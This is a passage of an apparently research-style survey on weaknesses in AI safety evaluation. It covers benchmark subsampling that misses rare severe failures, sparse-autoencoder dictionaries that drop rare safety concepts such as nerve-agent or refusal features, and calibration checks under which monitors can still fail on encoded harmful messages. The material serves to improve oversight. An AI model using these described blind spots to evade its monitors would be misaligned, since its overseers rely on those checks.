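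Sampling the same number of prompts from every dataset did make broad weaknesses easy to find. With 200 prompts, the margin of error on the OR-Bench score is only about four points, and the developers could see that more than half of the datasets scoring below 0.8 were jailbreak attacks. Their breakdown by subject would have been much less useful for this because most of the 16 types of risk, such as violence or medical advice, had safety rates above 95%. Those rates are probably so high because the breakdown counts a needless refusal as safe.

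A dataset's score can still hide a rare failure. If five of a dataset's 2,000 prompts reveal a severe failure, a sample of 200 misses all five 59% of the time. We can't tell from the 86.41% whether this happened. In that figure, a harmful answer about weapons also has the same weight as a refusal to explain how to kill a Python program.

### Subsets designed to keep failures

Few of the methods above are designed to preserve severe failures. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) reports large reductions in "high error risk", which is the risk of choosing a subset whose estimated scores are unusually far from the full benchmark's. Reducing that risk makes the mean more reliable but does not directly address the model's rare failures.

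Jiang, Yuan and Li (2026), in *MemRiskBench*, come closer. Their benchmark has 120 scripted episodes in which an AI agent can misuse stored information, for example by disclosing one user's data to another. There are 24 episodes for each of five types of risk. They choose a subset S that maximises

rank correlation(S) + risk coverage(S) + high-risk detection(S)

where risk coverage is the share of risk types that appear in S, and high-risk detection is the share of high-risk models that S identifies. They compared subsets of 24 episodes on five small language models.

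| Subset | Rank correlation | Risk coverage | High-risk detection | Failures included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.73 | 94% | 60% | 20% |
| Equal numbers from each risk type | 0.70 | 100% | 35% | 18% |
| Episodes on which models disagree most | 0.98 | 100% | 100% | 29% |
| Jiang and colleagues' method | 0.98 | 100% | 100% | 32% |

Including every type of risk was not enough to identify the high-risk models. The new method identified them, but so did choosing the episodes on which the models disagreed most. Jiang and colleagues define "high-risk" as the two of the five models with the lowest pass rates, regardless of how severe their failures were, so detecting them is close to ranking the models correctly.

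The last column, which is more relevant to rare failures, shows that even the new method left about two-thirds of the failures out of the subset. Random sampling isn't biased against rare failures. Jiang and colleagues argue that shortening a benchmark tends to discard rare, severe events in particular, but their random subsets kept 20% of the episodes and 20% of the failures, as expected by chance. Failures are so rare, however, that a subset containing a proportional number of them may contain none.

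Another approach is to separate the search for failures from the estimate of the mean. *ProEval* (2026) uses one model of where failures are likely, with one rule for choosing items that make the estimate of the mean more precise and another for choosing items to find regions where the tested model fails. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) starts with prompts that produced no failure in five responses and uses their text to predict which would produce a failure if more responses were sampled. The top-ranked 10% of prompts contained 25.4% of the hidden failures of a Qwen model and 18.7% of those of a Gemma model, compared with 10% for a random choice. For both models, at least roughly three-quarters of the hidden failures were still among the other prompts.

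### When a subset is enough

Most uses of evaluations don't require finding every severe failure. During training, for example, developers may want to compare dozens of versions of a model on dozens of benchmarks. Bowyer and colleagues recommend their method for this kind of work, where the new models resemble the source models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, go further and skip whole benchmarks. They collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two numbers per model explain most of the variation. From a model's scores on five benchmarks, they could predict the others with a median error of 3.93 points. Their predictions preserved 92.1% of pairwise rankings, allowing a five-point margin.

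Their scores come mostly from tests of mathematics, coding, tool use and knowledge, so this is weak evidence about safety. But Spagliardi and colleagues' results on SafetyBench suggest that small subsets can also rank models fairly well on safety. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that running a benchmark can show where a model fails, even if the model's score was predictable.

*EffiEval* (Wang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) argues that a subset only needs to preserve rankings, because absolute scores change with the mix and difficulty of the items. Its method selects prompts that together activate as many parts of a model's network as possible. On 100 items from GSM8K, a mathematics test, it ranked models better than random sampling did but estimated their scores less accurately, with an error of 4.1 points against 2.9 for random sampling. This suits someone choosing between models, but a developer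 deciding whether a model is safe enough to release also needs accurate scores, since the safest of several models may still be dangerous.

Subsets also suit regression tests, which check that a change hasn't made a model worse. Suppose two versions of a model each pass 95% of items and get different results on 4% of them. If the developer runs both versions on the same 200 items, the standard error of the difference in their scores is about 1.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.2 if each version gets a separate random sample of 200.

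However, reusing a subset means that every test misses any failure outside it. In the 2,000-item example, a developer who tests five versions on the same 200 random items has a 59% chance of never running any of the five severe items. Drawing a new sample for each version reduces that chance to about 7% but makes comparisons between versions noisier.

If the developer can recognise the severe items in advance, there is a cheaper solution, which is to run all five every time and sample 195 of the other 1,995. The full score is then approximately

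(5 · s_severe + 1,995 · s_other) / 2,000

where s_severe is the score on the five severe items and s_other is the score on the sample of the others. This takes no more computation than a random 200, and the developer can report the five severe results separately. It doesn't help with severe failures on items that nobody thought to label as severe.

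## Which concepts drop out of a shared feature dictionary?

Auditors use feature dictionaries partly to find problems that nobody thought to test for. But if a dictionary has no feature for a dangerous concept, an auditor who reads only the list of active features cannot tell that anything is missing.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

At each token, a language model's internal state is a vector x. In three of the four models that share the SharedSAE dictionary of Ognev and colleagues, it has 2,048 numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) first passes x through an encoder, which computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary:

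f = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then approximates the state as a weighted sum of directions, one per feature:

x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

The version in Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, minimises the average over tokens of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active features so that only a few are active at a time, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Instead of using a penalty, SharedSAE keeps the 128 strongest of its 32,768 features at each token and sets the rest to zero.

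Researchers describe a feature by looking at the text that activates it most. An auditor can watch for worrying features, and can also change a feature's strength to see how the model's behaviour changes. In 2024, Anthropic found features in Claude 3 Sonnet that seemed to respond to deception, power-seeking and dangerous content, and setting their strengths by hand changed the model's output in the ways their descriptions would suggest. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that these were selected successes, and that nobody measured how well the features would work as monitors.

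Training dictionaries takes a lot of compute. Shi and colleagues report that Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 dictionaries for three Gemma 2 models, took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. Sharing one dictionary across a model's layers can reduce duplicated work. In one experiment, a shared dictionary performed better than separate ones with the same total number of features, but at large scale it took about twice the training compute to reach the same loss.

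Sharing a dictionary across models doesn't necessarily reduce the compute needed for training either. SharedSAE has 478 million trainable parameters, the same as four dedicated SAEs of equal width. Most of the saving comes from writing the feature descriptions only once, and researchers can reuse them when they attach a fifth model.

### One dictionary for four models

The four models split text into tokens differently, so one may treat "1989" as a single token while another uses "198" and "9". Ognev and colleagues first match up stretches of text that are the same in every model. At each matched position, model m's encoder computes its feature strengths aₘ, and the active features are the 128 largest entries of

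Σ aₘ / ‖aₘ‖

Dividing by the length ‖aₘ‖ gives each model equal weight. In an early version without this step, Gemma 3 had 93% of the weight because its internal states are much larger.

Each model's decoder then reconstructs that model's state from its own feature strengths, and also from every other model's. Reconstructing from the other models' strengths pushes each feature to mean the same thing in all four models. In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model selects the features alone, because an auditor will normally run only one model at a time.

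Ognev and colleagues attach a new model by freezing everything they have already trained and fitting only an encoder and decoder for that model. They tested this by leaving out each of the four models in turn and attaching it afterwards. The attached model's reconstructions explained about 97% to 98% as much variance as a dedicated SAE's. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a fine-tuned version of one of the original models, the figure was 100.6%.

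That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test text came from English educational web pages, which contain few requests that a chat model would refuse or harmful instructions that it might follow. If fine-tuning had introduced a dangerous behaviour that the original four models lack, the frozen dictionary would have no dedicated feature for it, and this test would probably not reveal the omission.

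Concepts that only one of the four models represents may also be more likely to drop out, since training rewards features that help reconstruct all four. Ognev and colleagues found only 24 features that respond in just one model, perhaps because the models are similar and share nearly all their concepts, or because training left out the ones they don't share. Sharing can also help when the models have the same concepts. In a test on synthetic data with 512 known concepts, the shared dictionary recovered more of them than separate dictionaries did.

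### How close is "near-dedicated"?

Ognev and colleagues describe the quality as near-dedicated mainly because SharedSAE keeps 96.6% of the explained variance. The table shows the errors instead.

| | Dedicated, mean | Shared, mean | Dedicated, Qwen3 | Shared, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance not explained | 16.9% | 19.7% | 16.2% | 19.6% |
| Prediction loss not recovered | 3.7% | 4.3% | 2.6% | 4.2% |
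| Change in next-token probabilities (KL) | 0.274 | 0.330 | 0.186 | 0.309 |

For the last two rows, the researchers replaced the model's internal states with the dictionary's reconstructions and let the model continue. A loss of 0% would mean the model's predictions were as good as before, and a loss of 100% would mean the reconstructions were no better than using the average state everywhere. On these measures, the shared dictionary's errors are 16% to 20% larger on average, but for Qwen3 alone, the change in next-token probabilities is 66% larger.

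None of these figures says much about rare concepts. Ognev and colleagues computed explained variance on 20,000 held-out tokens. If a concept occurs independently on one token in a million, the chance that it appears there at all is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^20,000 ≈ 2%

The paper acknowledges that its pooled scores give rare tokens little weight, and it looks separately at some rare features, such as those for the plain words "free", "United" and "bar". These examples were selected because their 15 strongest activations were at the same positions in all four models, so they show that rare features can transfer but not how often they do.

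A broader comparison covered 27,439 features. For 925 of them, the strengths in different models were almost uncorrelated. These features were mostly rare, with a median of 76 activations per 300,000 tokens, compared with 1,359 for features whose strengths agreed well across models. They made up 0.1% of all activations, so they hardly affected the average.

Ognev and colleagues similarly tested the descriptions on a sample of 100 features. Of these, 20 were active on fewer than 0.1% of tokens, although most features in the dictionary are about that rare. Only 10.6% of the shared descriptions passed a strict clarity threshold when tested on a model, about the same as for the best dedicated SAE. The researchers don't report a separate pass rate for rare features.

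They also searched for 13 families of concepts from earlier interpretability research. Most candidates failed, but those that passed include features for praise, hedging and general negative emotion. The negative emotion feature, which they found using texts about wrongdoing and distress, is the closest to a safety concept. They do not report testing whether the dictionary detects harmful requests.

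Some unusual text never reached the training data because the matching procedure dropped the rest of a passage whenever it failed, which happened in 9 of 11,505 passages. Seven failures involved scripts such as Khmer, Hebrew and Lao, and the other two involved strings of 17 digits. This hardly matters in a mostly English collection, but a developer who trained on many languages, or on requests encoded as numbers, could lose much more. The overall share of text matched would not show which languages or encodings were missing.

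### Why training neglects rare concepts

A dictionary with limited room, like a small distilled monitor, drops the concepts whose omission raises its average loss least. If a concept is active on one token in a million and leaving it out adds an error e on each of those tokens, the average error rises by only a millionth of e. A feature that reduced the error by a thousandth of e on 1% of tokens would lower the average ten times as much, so training favours common concepts.

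Anthropic found in 2024 that a concept's frequency in the training data predicted fairly well whether a dictionary of a given size had a feature for it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary, with about 34 million features, had features for only about 60% of them. Muhamed and colleagues cite that work for the rule of thumb that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens may need a dictionary of a billion features.

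Muhamed and colleagues tried to avoid such enormous dictionaries by specialising smaller ones. They started with 9,200 tokens of physics text, retrieved 13.9 million similar tokens from a general web collection, and fine-tuned an existing SAE on them. The fine-tuned SAE's features covered more of the rare physics words than those of an SAE fine-tuned on the general collection.

They also tried replacing the average loss with a tilted one:

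(1/t) · log( (1/N) · Σ exp(t · Lᵢ) )

where Lᵢ is the loss on token i and N is the number of tokens in the batch. As t approaches zero this becomes the ordinary average, and as t grows it approaches the largest single loss. If 999 tokens have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 10, the average is 1.009, while the tilted loss with t = 1 is about 3.2. Training then has a much stronger reason to fix the one bad token. Muhamed and colleagues found that this helped detect more concepts, at some cost in how precisely researchers could control individual ones.

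In one experiment, a specialised dictionary helped remove gender information from a classifier that guesses people's professions, and accuracy on the worst-served group rose by 12.5%. But gender is a common concept, so the physics result is better evidence about rare ones. Both methods also require the developer to know which subject to specialise in.

Later experiments suggest that an SAE can explain most of the variance while missing most of the features. Korznikov and colleagues (2026), whose study Shi and colleagues review, tested SAEs on synthetic data made from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. Two popular types of SAE explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. Other types recovered up to 43%. The synthetic features were unrelated to one another, so recovering features from real models may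 be easier or harder.

A concept can also have a feature that fails in exactly the cases an auditor cares about. Suppose 9% of tokens concern weapons other than nerve agents, and 1% concern nerve agents. If a weapons feature and a nerve-agent feature are both active on the latter, each with strength 1, the average sparsity penalty is proportional to

0.09 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.11

If the nerve-agent feature represents both "weapon" and "nerve agent", it can reconstruct the state alone, so the weapons feature stays inactive and the penalty falls to 0.10. The reconstruction is identical, but anyone monitoring the weapons feature will miss every nerve-agent token.

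Chanin and colleagues (2025) called this absorption and, as Shi and colleagues recount, found a real case in Gemma 2 2B. A feature for words beginning with S did not activate on "short", where a more specific feature activated instead. Absorption rates averaged up to about 35% and increased with dictionary size, so enlarging a dictionary to capture rare concepts can make its general features miss examples they should detect. These tests covered only spelling, and nobody knows how often absorption affects safety concepts.

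### Different data, different dictionary

Whether a concept is rare depends on the training text. Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, tested this with the refusal direction, a direction in a chat model's internal states associated with refusing requests. They trained an SAE on the states of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat as it processed ordinary web text. The SAE could not reconstruct the refusal direction from a few meaningful features, and its most relevant feature was worse at steering the model than the direction itself. An SAE trained on chat data for the same model did better at both reconstruction and steering.

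These were interim results on one small model, but the explanation is plausible because web pages contain few refusals. SharedSAE's educational web pages probably contain few too. Ognev and colleagues tested their dictionary on Wikipedia and found that the four models still used its features in similar ways. But Wikipedia is close in style to educational text, and the models could use the features identically even if they all lacked one for the same concept.

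Two training runs on identical data can give different dictionaries. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained SAEs on Pythia-160M with different random seeds and paired up the features with the most similar directions. The average cosine similarity was 0.81, but of the features active on the same token in either run, only 40% were active in both. With 40 active features per token, the two runs had about 23 in common.

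A lower reconstruction error didn't increase the overlap between runs. A variant with a more powerful encoder reduced the error from 0.166 to 0.148, but the overlap fell slightly, to 37.5%. Another variant, which allowed negative feature strengths, had a higher error of 0.177 and an overlap of 63%.

Some studies find less instability. Shi and colleagues describe a 2025 comparison of two small dictionaries in which 94% of the features in one had a close match in the other. They also cite a 2026 study in which the features that changed between runs were mostly rare ones with little effect on the model's predictions. These findings are somewhat reassuring about typical features, but less so about rare ones, because a rare feature has little effect on average however important it is.

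Freezing a shared dictionary solves part of the problem, because the descriptions stay attached to the same features when researchers add a model. But if the dictionary has no feature for a concept, that concept is missing for every attached model. A developer could train a second dictionary with a different seed and check whether the important safety concepts have features in both.

### Reconstruction and usefulness

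A dictionary can be useful even if it reconstructs poorly. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026), researchers used SAE features to bring back concepts that developers had tried to remove from image generators. In one case, they degraded the dictionary until its explained variance fell from 0.78 to 0.47, and the concept came back just as often. Their method adds back the unexplained part of each state unchanged, so poor reconstruction does less damage than it would in most uses.

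Shi and colleagues review work on a proprietary language model, and its results suggest why variance is a poor guide to importance. Researchers split the model's representations of various concepts into a small part, typically containing 6% to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. When they swapped the small part for another concept's, that concept appeared among the model's five most likely outputs in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they swapped the remainder. A dictionary that preserved the remainder but lost the small part would score well on explained variance while losing most of what affects the output in this test. Shi and colleagues found no independent replication of this result.

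### Checking one concept at a time

A more direct check uses a list of safety concepts and labelled examples of each, such as requests about nerve agents alongside similar but harmless chemistry questions. For each concept, the developer trains a linear probe on the model's raw internal states and compares it with the best single feature in the dictionary. The developer chooses that feature using one set of examples and tests it on another.

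If the probe does much better, the next step is to find out where the concept went. Let r = x − x̂ be the residual, the part of the state that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. For a linear probe with weights w,

w · x = w · x̂ + w · r

Suppose the probe's score is on average 5 points higher on nerve-agent requests than on harmless ones. If the reconstruction accounts for only 1 of those points, 80% of the difference is in the residual. A model can represent a concept in more than one direction, so the developer should also train new probes on the reconstruction x̂ and on the residual r.

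| Probe on raw state | Best single feature | Probe on reconstruction | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Works | The dictionary has a usable feature |
| Works | Fails | Works | The concept is spread over several features |
| Works | Fails | Fails | The dictionary dropped the concept, and a probe on the residual should find it |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The model may not represent the concept, or the examples are too few |

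Running the same comparison on a dedicated SAE shows whether sharing caused the loss. If the dedicated SAE also lacks the concept, training a separate one for each model won't help.

The residual is worth examining because it isn't just noise. In a 2025 study that Shi and colleagues review, researchers could predict part of it from the model's state. Larger dictionaries also tended to make their biggest errors in the same contexts as smaller ones. However, the predictable structure may not correspond to any concept a person would recognise, so the labelled examples are necessary.

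The probe on the raw state helps the developer distinguish concepts the dictionary missed from concepts the model barely represents. In a 2024 study of models trained on chess games, the best dictionaries scored 0.48 at identifying properties of the board, while linear probes scored 0.98. The probes did worse on some concepts of chess strategy, and the dictionaries were weakest on those same concepts.

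In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) add useful controls from work on images. They let several features together count as a match for one concept, in case the dictionary has split it up. They also use pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain or a striped belly, and check that the matched features switch on or off accordingly. For a monitor, the equivalent would be two prompts that differ only in the dangerous element.

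Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained dictionary, because a large enough collection of random features will match some concepts by luck. This also matters for language models, where Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with parts frozen at their random starting values scored 0.87 on a standard test of how well descriptions fit features, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Klotz and colleagues also found that larger dictionaries matched more labels but often responded less reliably when an attribute changed.

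A probe is usually a better monitor than a dictionary feature when the developer can name the concept in advance and has labelled examples of it. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* that probes on the raw states were better than SAE features at recognising whether a question can be answered. Shi and colleagues cite a broader comparison in which probes also did better on average when labelled data were scarce, unbalanced or partly wrong.

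A dictionary is useful because it may reveal concepts nobody has named, but a list of named concepts can't test for those directly. A developer can still get indirect evidence by choosing the list after training the dictionary and grouping the concepts by how often they occur. If the dictionary has usable features for 90% of the common concepts but only 20% of concepts that occur once in a million tokens, it is probably missing many unnamed concepts that are equally rare.

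## What can be learned from how statisticians check approximate inference?

Statisticians were replacing slow computations with faster approximations long before safety monitors existed, and they have developed several checks that don't rely on an average score. Most of this work concerns Bayesian inference, a method for working out which explanations fit some data and how well.

Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, introduce the idea with a ball that someone throws with a fixed force at an unknown angle. The prior is a probability distribution that describes how plausible each angle is before anyone measures anything. The likelihood is the probability of the measured distance at a given angle, allowing for wind. Bayes' theorem combines them into the posterior, which describes how plausible each angle is after the measurement:

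posterior(angle | distance) ∝ prior(angle) × likelihood(distance | angle)

If the ball lands 13 metres away, the posterior has two peaks, because a low throw and a high throw can both travel that far.

Most real posteriors have no simple formula, so statisticians usually approximate them with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws a long series of samples whose distribution gradually approaches the posterior. MCMC is accurate if it runs for long enough, but statisticians have to rerun it for every new data set. In this comparison, it corresponds to the full safety tool.

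Two common shortcuts are variational inference and amortized inference. Variational inference searches a family of simple distributions, such as Gaussians (bell curves), for the one closest to the posterior. Amortized inference trains a neural network on simulated pairs of parameters and data, and the network then returns an approximate posterior for any new data set almost instantly. Deistler and colleagues trained such a network on 1,000 simulated throws. Semantic entropy probes use the same kind of amortization.

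### A small divergence can hide a large error

To find the closest distribution, variational inference needs a measure of closeness. The usual one is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which also appears in the distillation losses above. For an approximation q and a true posterior p, it is

KL(q ‖ p) = average, over draws θ from q, of log( q(θ) / p(θ) )

The divergence is zero when q and p are identical. It isn't symmetric, because KL(q ‖ p) averages over draws from q, while KL(p ‖ q) averages over draws from p. Suppose an event has a probability of 1% under p and zero under q, and q is otherwise proportional to p. KL(q ‖ p) is then −log 0.99, or about 0.01, because draws from q never include the event. KL(p ‖ q) is infinite, because 1% of the draws from p are impossible under q.

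Variational inference normally fits an approximation q to the true posterior p by minimising KL(q ‖ p), since q is easy to sample from and p isn't. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, list this objective among the reasons why variational approximations go wrong, because it does too little to penalise a q that gives too little probability to extreme values. Amortized inference usually minimises KL(p ‖ q), so a poorly trained network tends to produce posteriors that are too wide. Li, Vehtari and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Bayesian Workflow*, consider this the better error because a later step can often correct it.

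The loss that Lee and colleagues used for their distilled monitor contains KL(teacher ‖ student), which compares the probabilities the two models give to each verdict on a single input. This direction of the divergence discourages the student from ruling out a verdict that the teacher considers possible. But training averages the divergence over inputs, so failures on rare inputs barely affect the loss. If the teacher gives a prompt a 99% probability of harm and the student gives it 1%, the divergence on that prompt is 4.5. If one prompt in 10,000 is like this, such prompts add only 0.00045 to the average loss.

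Even a small divergence guarantees little about the tails. In a counterexample from Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues (2020), in *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds*, the approximation is a Gaussian with a variance of 1, and the true posterior is a t-distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails. The variance of a t-distribution with h degrees of freedom is

h / (h − 2)

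This is 201 when h is 2.01, and it grows without limit as h approaches 2, but KL(q ‖ p) stays below 0.12. Huggins and colleagues note that KL values from 1 to nearly 500 occur easily in practice, so 0.12 would look like an excellent fit. With h at 2.01, about one draw in 100 from the true posterior is more than 10 units from the centre, while the probability of such a draw under the Gaussian is about 10⁻²³.

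Large errors don't require a posterior with nearly infinite variance. An earlier paper, *Practical Bounds on the Error of Bayesian Posterior Approximations* (Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues, 2018), gives an example in which both distributions are Gaussian. A divergence of 5, well within the usual range, allows the estimated mean to be wrong by 148 of the approximation's own standard deviations. Reversing the direction of the divergence doesn't fix the problem either. The 2020 paper describes a pair of distributions for which a measure at least as large as KL(p ‖ q) stays below 0.4 while the approximation's variance can be too large by any factor.

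A small divergence does guarantee something. If it is δ, and δ is less than 1, the two distributions' probabilities for any interval differ by at most

√(δ / 2)

When δ is 0.12, the bound allows a difference of about 24 percentage points. Guaranteeing a rare region's probability to within 0.1 percentage points would require a δ of 0.000002 or less. The bound on disagreement within a slice is likewise useful for large regions but nearly uninformative for small ones.

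Huggins and colleagues prefer to bound the errors in the quantities that people report, such as means and standard deviations. They use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, so a small amount of probability far from the rest counts heavily. If the 2-Wasserstein distance is at most ε, the mean and every standard deviation are wrong by at most ε. But the bounds they can compute are often very loose. In one case the bound was 15, but the fit's standard deviations were wrong by only 0.03.

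### The largest weights

Another approach is to look for places where the approximation gives far too little probability. A statistician draws samples from q and gives each one an importance weight:

w(θ) = p(θ) / q(θ)

A weighted average of the samples then estimates the average under p. Dividing by the sum of the weights cancels any constant factor in p, so the statistician can compute the weights from the prior times the likelihood without normalizing it.

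Suppose a region has a probability of 10% under p but only 0.1% under q. Samples from that region get a weight of 100, and all others get about 0.9. Among 1,000 samples, the statistician can expect one from the region, and that sample carries a tenth of the total weight. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², falls from 1,000 to roughly 90. The evidence of such a problem is all in the few largest weights. The average weight doesn't reveal it, because its expected value is 1 however bad q is, provided that q covers everything p does.

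Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2017), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, describe a way to make a weighted average less dependent on one or two samples with unusually large weights. From S samples, they take the M largest weights, where M is the smaller of S/5 and 3√S, or about 134 for 2,000 samples. They fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to these weights and replace them with the values that the fitted distribution predicts.

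The fit also gives an estimate, k̂ ("k-hat"), of how heavy the tail of the weights is. For a positive k, the chance of a weight above some large value w falls roughly as

w^(−1/k)

When k is 0.5, weights ten times as large are 100 times as rare. At 0.7 they are about 27 times as rare, and at 1 they are only ten times as rare. When k is above 0.5, the weights have infinite variance, but the smoothed average still converges at a practical speed until k reaches about 0.7. Above 0.7, Vehtari and colleagues recommend warning the user that the result is unreliable.

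Yao and colleagues proposed k̂ as a test of variational inference itself. If k̂ is below 0.7, they conclude that the approximation is close enough to the true posterior and recommend improving it further by reweighting. If k̂ is higher, they suggest adjusting the method or switching to MCMC. k̂ has a fixed threshold, whereas the KL objective has no natural scale. It also applies to the particular data set being analysed.

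Huggins and colleagues disputed the conclusion about closeness. They tested three fits to a well-known problem about the effects of a treatment at eight schools, and treated long MCMC runs as the truth. The errors in the table can be judged against the overall scale of the problem, which is about 10.

| | Original model | Rewritten model, lighter tails | Rewritten model, heavier tails |
|---|---|---|---|
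| k̂ | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Error in means | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Error in standard deviations | 1.1 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Error in covariances | 8.4 | 0.95 | 1.3 |
| Means, after reweighting | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Standard deviations, after reweighting | 1.2 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Covariances, after reweighting | 5.4 | 0.45 | 0.32 |

The fit with a k̂ of 0.40 was less accurate than the one with 0.55 on all three measures, but more accurate after reweighting. This can happen because large weights arise only where the approximation q gives too little probability, so making the tails of q heavier lowers k̂ even if it makes q too wide. In a second example, a regression with two strongly correlated parameters, the approximation ignored the correlation. Its covariance error was 0.72 on a scale of 0.93, yet k̂ was only 0.34. Reweighting cut the error to 0.11.

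So k̂ is good evidence about whether reweighting will work, but poor evidence about how accurate the raw approximation is. This matters little to anyone who follows Yao and colleagues' advice to always reweight. But someone who uses k̂ to approve the raw approximation and then deploys it without reweighting could be badly misled.

The weights can also miss a region completely. In the example above, there is a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 samples comes from the neglected region, in which case all the weights are equal and the approximation looks perfect. Dax, Heimel and Louppe (2026), in *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning*, think this is unlikely for amortized networks, because training heavily penalises missing regions and a network that failed so badly would probably be inaccurate elsewhere too. They still rate importance weights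 among the strongest checks available.

### A check that a useless answer passes

Amortized networks need little compute per data set, so statisticians can test a method on many data sets at once, usually with simulation-based calibration. They draw a parameter value from the prior, simulate data from it, and use the network to draw, say, 99 samples from the posterior for those data. They count how many of the 99 are below the true value that generated the data, then repeat this for hundreds of simulated data sets. If the posteriors are correct, every count from 0 to 99 is equally likely, because the true value is itself a random draw from the correct posterior.

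The pattern of counts indicates how the posteriors are wrong. If they are too narrow, the true value often falls outside all the samples, and the counts pile up near 0 and 99. If they are too wide, the counts pile up in the middle. Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues (2026) point out in *BayesFlow 2* that the check usually takes hundreds of fits, which is a serious burden with MCMC but takes very little compute with a trained network.

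But a network that ignores the data also passes. Suppose it returns the prior over throwing angles whatever the distance. The true angle and all 99 samples are then draws from the prior, so every count is again equally likely. Dax and colleagues note that errors for different data sets can cancel in the same way, since the test pools the data sets.

A monitor can have this fault. If 1% of traffic is harmful, a monitor that gives every input a 1% probability of harm is perfectly calibrated, because 1% of the inputs it scores at 1% are harmful. But it is useless, because it scores harmful and harmless inputs the same. A developer would notice this from its AUROC of 0.5, but could easily miss the same problem in a monitor that works on ordinary text and gives every encoded message the average probability of harm for encoded messages. That monitor is calibrated both overall and within the encoded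 slice, yet it can't distinguish harmful encoded messages from harmless ones. Checking calibration in each slice is therefore not enough without also checking recall and false alarms there.

Statisticians have a partial remedy. Dax and colleagues write that a network returning the prior would pass any joint calibration test, but their tests rank quantities that depend on the parameters alone. Li and colleagues also mention ranking the samples by likelihood, meaning how well each explains the data. This can expose a network that returns the prior, because the angle that produced a 13-metre throw will usually explain it better than an angle drawn at random. By default, Li and colleagues rank the parameters themselves and, as a second check, compare the network's estimates with the true values.

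Even a useful network can pass calibration tests and get the tails wrong. Alokda, Porciani and Eggemeier (2026), in *Coverage is not enough*, trained one to estimate a property of the early universe from simulated maps of matter. It passed both simulation-based calibration and a stricter test. They then compared its posteriors with those from a conventional likelihood calculation on 1,000 simulated universes, all with the same true value. Using the best-understood summary of the maps, they obtained these rank correlations between the two methods:

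| Feature of the posterior | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.97 |
| Skewness (asymmetry) | 0.89 |
| Standard deviation | 0.48 |
| Kurtosis (heaviness of the tails) | −0.18 |

The network and the conventional method agreed almost perfectly about the centre of the posterior, but not at all about which posteriors had heavy tails. The correlations somewhat exaggerate this disagreement because the conventional method gave nearly the same standard deviation and kurtosis every time, leaving little variation to correlate with. Most of the differences were under about 25%. However, the network's posteriors had systematically heavier tails, and its estimates were sometimes less certain with two summaries of the maps than with either one alone, although the extra information should have helped.

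### Testing one observation at a time

Simulation-based calibration is a global check: it tests an approximation on average over inputs. A local check tests it at one particular input. Dax and colleagues describe a popular local method that uses a classifier. The statistician shows it pairs consisting of a data set and a parameter value. In half of the pairs, the value is the one that generated the data. In the other half, it is a sample from the approximate posterior for the same data. If the approximation is exact, nobody can tell the two kinds apart. Otherwise, if the classifier gives a pair a probability c of being genuine,

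c / (1 − c) ≈ p(θ | x) / q(θ | x)

This again gives the importance weight, but without requiring a formula for the likelihood. A network that returned the prior would fail immediately, because the classifier would learn that genuine angles fit their distances.

Local checks take more computation, often requiring many extra simulations and another neural network. Deistler and colleagues warn that this network can make its own errors. According to Li and colleagues, the classifier test is both necessary and sufficient in theory, but in practice its results can depend heavily on how the statistician designs and trains the classifier. An alternative, posterior simulation-based calibration, repeats the calibration exercise around the data set in hand. It requires new simulations for every data set and a network trained on inputs twice as large.

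Testing every individual input has a theoretical limit too. A 95% credible region is a set of parameter values that should contain the true one 95% of the time. Cabezas, Santos and colleagues (2025) explain in *CP4SBI* that, without strong assumptions, no method can guarantee exactly 95% for each possible data set unless it sometimes returns a uselessly large region. A method can, however, guarantee at least 95% on average within each group of similar data sets. Theirs uses a regression tree to find groups where the approximation's scores behave differently, so the statistician doesn't have to name the groups in advance. It then sets a separate cut-off for each group, using simulated examples from that group.

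### Checking each case and falling back

Li and colleagues' Amortized Bayesian Workflow combines cheap and expensive methods and decides separately for each data set which one to use.

1. The neural network produces samples from the posterior. The workflow accepts them if the data set resembles the training simulations. It measures resemblance by the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the average simulation after adjusting for how much each summary of the data normally varies. Anything further out than 95% of the simulations goes to the next step.
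2. Pareto-smoothed importance sampling reweights the network's samples. The workflow accepts the result if k̂ is at most 0.7.
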